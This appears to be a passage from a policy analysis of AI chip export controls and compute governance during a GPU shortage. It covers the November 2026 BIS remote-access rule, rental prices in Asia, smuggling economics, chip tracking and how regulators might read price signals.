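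A developer with $15 million could have trained a model above the European threshold in October 2025 but not six months later. Higher GPU rents reduce the number of developers the law covers without making the models below the threshold weaker. Sastry and colleagues warn that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that lawmakers will have to revise the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. Training thresholds also miss the growing share of chips that labs use to run finished models.

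### The November export rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

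Under the rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center anywhere if it knows the data center will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These companies are based in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, or owned by a parent company there. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

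At 40% of top speed, 750 H100s do slightly less than 10^25 operations a year. They could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months, but the Grok 4 run would take more than 50 years. The limit therefore still allows a capable Chinese lab to train a useful model, though not a frontier one.

The rule tries to stop companies from splitting their use among several sites. It adds up access across "linked data centers", which share work as if they were one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company. An exporter must find out how the data center's operator checks its customers and who owns or controls those customers. If the operator can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use.

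The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data center that starts renting computing power above the limit to Chinese companies makes a new "transfer" that needs a license. Operators that were already doing this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts computing used only for recommending products or content, if the exporter reports it.

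A separate provision requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American parent company are exempt as long as their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Chips bound for the United Arab Emirates also need a license unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies.

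The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such services. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore argues that BIS may lack authority for parts of the rule. BIS also now says that a 2023 rule already covered much of this trade, which could expose companies to penalties for past deals. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable.

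Enforcing customer checks costs cloud providers less during a shortage. A provider with idle GPUs that refuses a doubtful customer loses almost all the rent that customer would have paid, but if other customers are waiting, it loses only the rent for the few days it takes to sign one of them. Regulators should therefore expect providers to be less careful in the next glut, even if the law stays the same.

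### Did the rule free up capacity in Asia?

The main source on the capacity that Chinese customers left behind in Asia is Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity. In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, he said that Asian neoclouds selling to companies such as Tencent had more than they could use and were offering it to American buyers, but he would not name the sellers. On his company's index, the price of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24.

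The rule seems to have caused only part of this drop, because Jain said the price had already been falling during October. The report by 聯合新聞網 that rents were plunging also relied on Jain, so it is not independent confirmation. SemiAnalysis' contract prices, which fell 10% in November, are better evidence of a decline, but they do not show its cause.

The amount of capacity at stake was also modest. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies used about 300 megawatts through neoclouds in four Asian countries, as Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Rally After Sell-Off* reports. By its conversion, that would power about 144,000 GB300s, which have as much computing power as roughly 330,000 H100s, or less than 2% of the world total this spring. If a 1% change in price changes demand by 0.4% to 1%, losing all those customers would lower rents by about 2% to 4% across the market. The drop could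 be larger for B300s, which Asian operators had been buying for Chinese customers. Operators have until February to apply for licenses, so more capacity may still become available.

### Selling chips abroad in a shortage

When factories are full, selling a chip to one customer leaves fewer for others. The H200 and Blackwell chips are made with the same family of TSMC processes and need the same kind of memory, so making even the older H200 for China uses scarce supply.

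The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If each was about as fast as an H100, together they would equal roughly three quarters of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped selling H200s to China. It still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the quarter to October, about 2% of its data-center sales.

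Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that US export controls on chips backfire. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He argues that they push Chinese developers toward Huawei's chips and give Chinese companies the income to improve them, and that America gains if the whole world builds on its technology. Some commentators make a similar argument about security, saying that China would be easier to influence if it depended on foreign chips.

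One reply to Huang, which Sastry and colleagues note, is that China was working toward its own chip industry long before October 2022. Another is that Nvidia's customers want about 18% more than it can deliver, so for now it can sell elsewhere whatever it doesn't sell to China, and developers there would write software for those chips too. Huang's remaining argument concerns the years after the shortage, when Nvidia will want customers and Chinese developers may no longer need its chips. That is a serious argument, but it is weaker if Chinese chipmakers can't get the equipment to expand. The MATCH Act, one of three chip bills now before Congress, would further restrict sales of such equipment to China.

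The three bills are close to becoming law. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed to include them in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass that bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. Lau and colleagues report that an earlier version would have made the ban permanent.

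### Smuggling and location checks

High foreign prices make smuggling worthwhile even when officials catch many shipments. A smuggler who buys a server for K and sells it for P breaks even, before other costs, when the chance of seizure is

q = 1 − K / P

In late 2025 a B300 server cost about $550,000 from the factory and sold for about $600,000 in China, so losing one server in twelve would have wiped out the profit. By late November 2026 the American price was $770,000 to $1.2 million and the Chinese asking price was $3.3 million. A smuggler could then lose 64% to 77% of shipments and still break even. These break-even figures leave out middlemen's cuts and the risk of prison, and few servers may sell at the asking price. Even so, seizing goods is a much weaker deterrent than it was a year ago.

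Enforcement has also been slow. Commerce Department agents investigated the Singapore company Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling, then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, until November 23, 2026 (Lau and colleagues).

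The Chip Security Act, the third of the bills, would require exported chips to have location tracking or some other way of monitoring inventory. Nvidia and others in an industry group used to say that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show government auditors where processors are. Political pressure probably explains the change, but the shortage made the requirement easier to impose because buyers who dislike it have few alternatives.

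Tracking chips would raise the chance of catching a smuggler but also create new risks. Sastry and colleagues warn that a central record of who has which chips would attract spies. They also warn that a mechanism for switching chips off remotely could let an attacker disable a data center.

### Who gets the chips at home?

The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the first chance to buy advanced chips before Nvidia sold them to China. Congress dropped it from the defense bill in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that the best chips should go to American companies, but said he did not know the details of the bill.

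Such a right is worth little when Nvidia has chips to spare, but in a shortage it is worth as much as the resale premium, which was $15,000 per chip in the earlier example. Without other conditions, hyperscalers would probably get most of that benefit and, as with Nvidia's queue, startups that rent would gain little. The November rule already gives American companies a milder preference. A Malaysian company needs a license to bring chips into Malaysia, while an American company building there does not, although both face the limits on serving Chinese customers.

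Governments can also help researchers by giving them computing time. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, partly using computing time that companies donated. Donating costs companies more when paying customers are waiting, a problem that governments avoid by owning their machines. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. At 90% use, renting the same capacity would have cost $73 million a year at October 2025 prices and $103 million at April 2026 prices, an increase that Isambard-AI's users avoided. They still couldn't train a frontier model, because repeating the Grok 4 training run on the whole machine would take more than seven years.

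### Few owners and private rules

Concentration makes oversight simpler. A regulator that received reports from five hyperscalers would cover 71% of the world's AI computing power, and one that also worked with Nvidia and TSMC could track most new chips from the start. Sastry and colleagues also warn that powerful companies may use the regulator for their own ends, and that strict licensing could keep competitors out.

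Nvidia has shown how much influence a dominant supplier can have. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, accused it of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill. President Trump personally pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned over his relationships with an Nvidia executive and with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. A government that depends on one company for a strategic product has reason to protect that company, though neither event shows that Nvidia controls export policy, and Congress has since moved toward stricter rules.

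Nvidia's own decisions can matter as much as the law. Sellers of its chips have told neoclouds that they won't supply those that rent any capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By contrast, BIS requires a license only above the equivalent of 750 H100s, and Nvidia's earlier policy barred only customers that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* (Leon) reports that Nvidia also told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

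Sellers' caution about an unclear new law probably explains most of this. The shortage lets them be cautious without losing many sales, since they can find other buyers for the chips they withhold. In a glut they would have to weigh the legal risk against lost sales. For neoclouds, the private rule is harder to contest than the public one. A company can appeal if BIS refuses it a license, but a neocloud that Nvidia's sellers turn away can only look for another supplier, and very few exist.

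### Subletting, resale and old chips

Most oversight starts with the first buyer or tenant, and a shortage encourages both to resell or sublet chips. A startup that sublets part of its cluster becomes a small cloud company, often without any system for checking customers. The startup's provider may not know who the subtenants are. Under the November rule, exporters face questions about indirect customers that are meant to identify the final user, but the answers become less reliable with each additional intermediary.

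Resale causes a similar problem. Nvidia knows who bought a server in 2023, but has no particular reason to know who bought it secondhand in 2026. Its tracking requirement covers only neoclouds outside the United States, so it misses other buyers, such as hobbyists and small companies that buy used cards. High rents also lead owners to keep using chips they would otherwise have scrapped.

Chips more than three years old make up 1/27 of all computing power ever made, or slightly under 4%, if production has tripled every year. That would be about 740,000 H100-equivalents this spring, more than xAI was using at the end of 2025. These chips use a lot of power and are scattered across many owners, so they don't threaten a policy of monitoring the most capable models. They matter more to a policy of keeping everyone below a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms let old hardware train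 better models each year.

### Could regulators use prices?

Comparing prices inside and outside China could help officials judge whether a control works. Chinese prices alone are less useful because a worldwide shortage also raises them. For B300 servers, the difference was small in late 2025 and is now very large, so Chinese buyers willing to break the law have only recently begun to pay much more because of the controls.

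However, H200s and A100s cost much less to rent in China than elsewhere this autumn, according to Shanghai Metals Market's quotes, so an official watching only rents might conclude that China had plenty of chips. Rents there were probably low partly because Chinese companies could rent newer chips abroad, and long contracts may also explain some of the gap. If the November rule works, rents in China should rise relative to rents elsewhere in early 2027, which gives regulators a way to test it.

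Officials can also misread why prices change. SpaceX had its own reasons for cutting its price, and according to CafeF, Anthropic might not renew its lease on SpaceX's H200s. But news of the cut broke six days after the rule took effect, so it could look like the effect of displaced Chinese demand. Price trackers also disagree with each other. In late November, Liquid Compute's B300 price was about a third lower than the implied price EconoTimes reported, so a regulator should follow changes within a single index and never compare price levels from different indexes.

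Officials can't tell from prices who is using a chip or what for. They need counts, and some are planned. BIS will receive monthly reports on chips that go to American companies in the five countries, and Malaysia will make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a country's chip imports rose without explanation while local rents fell and power use didn't rise to match, officials would have good reason to inspect, because the chips could have left the country.
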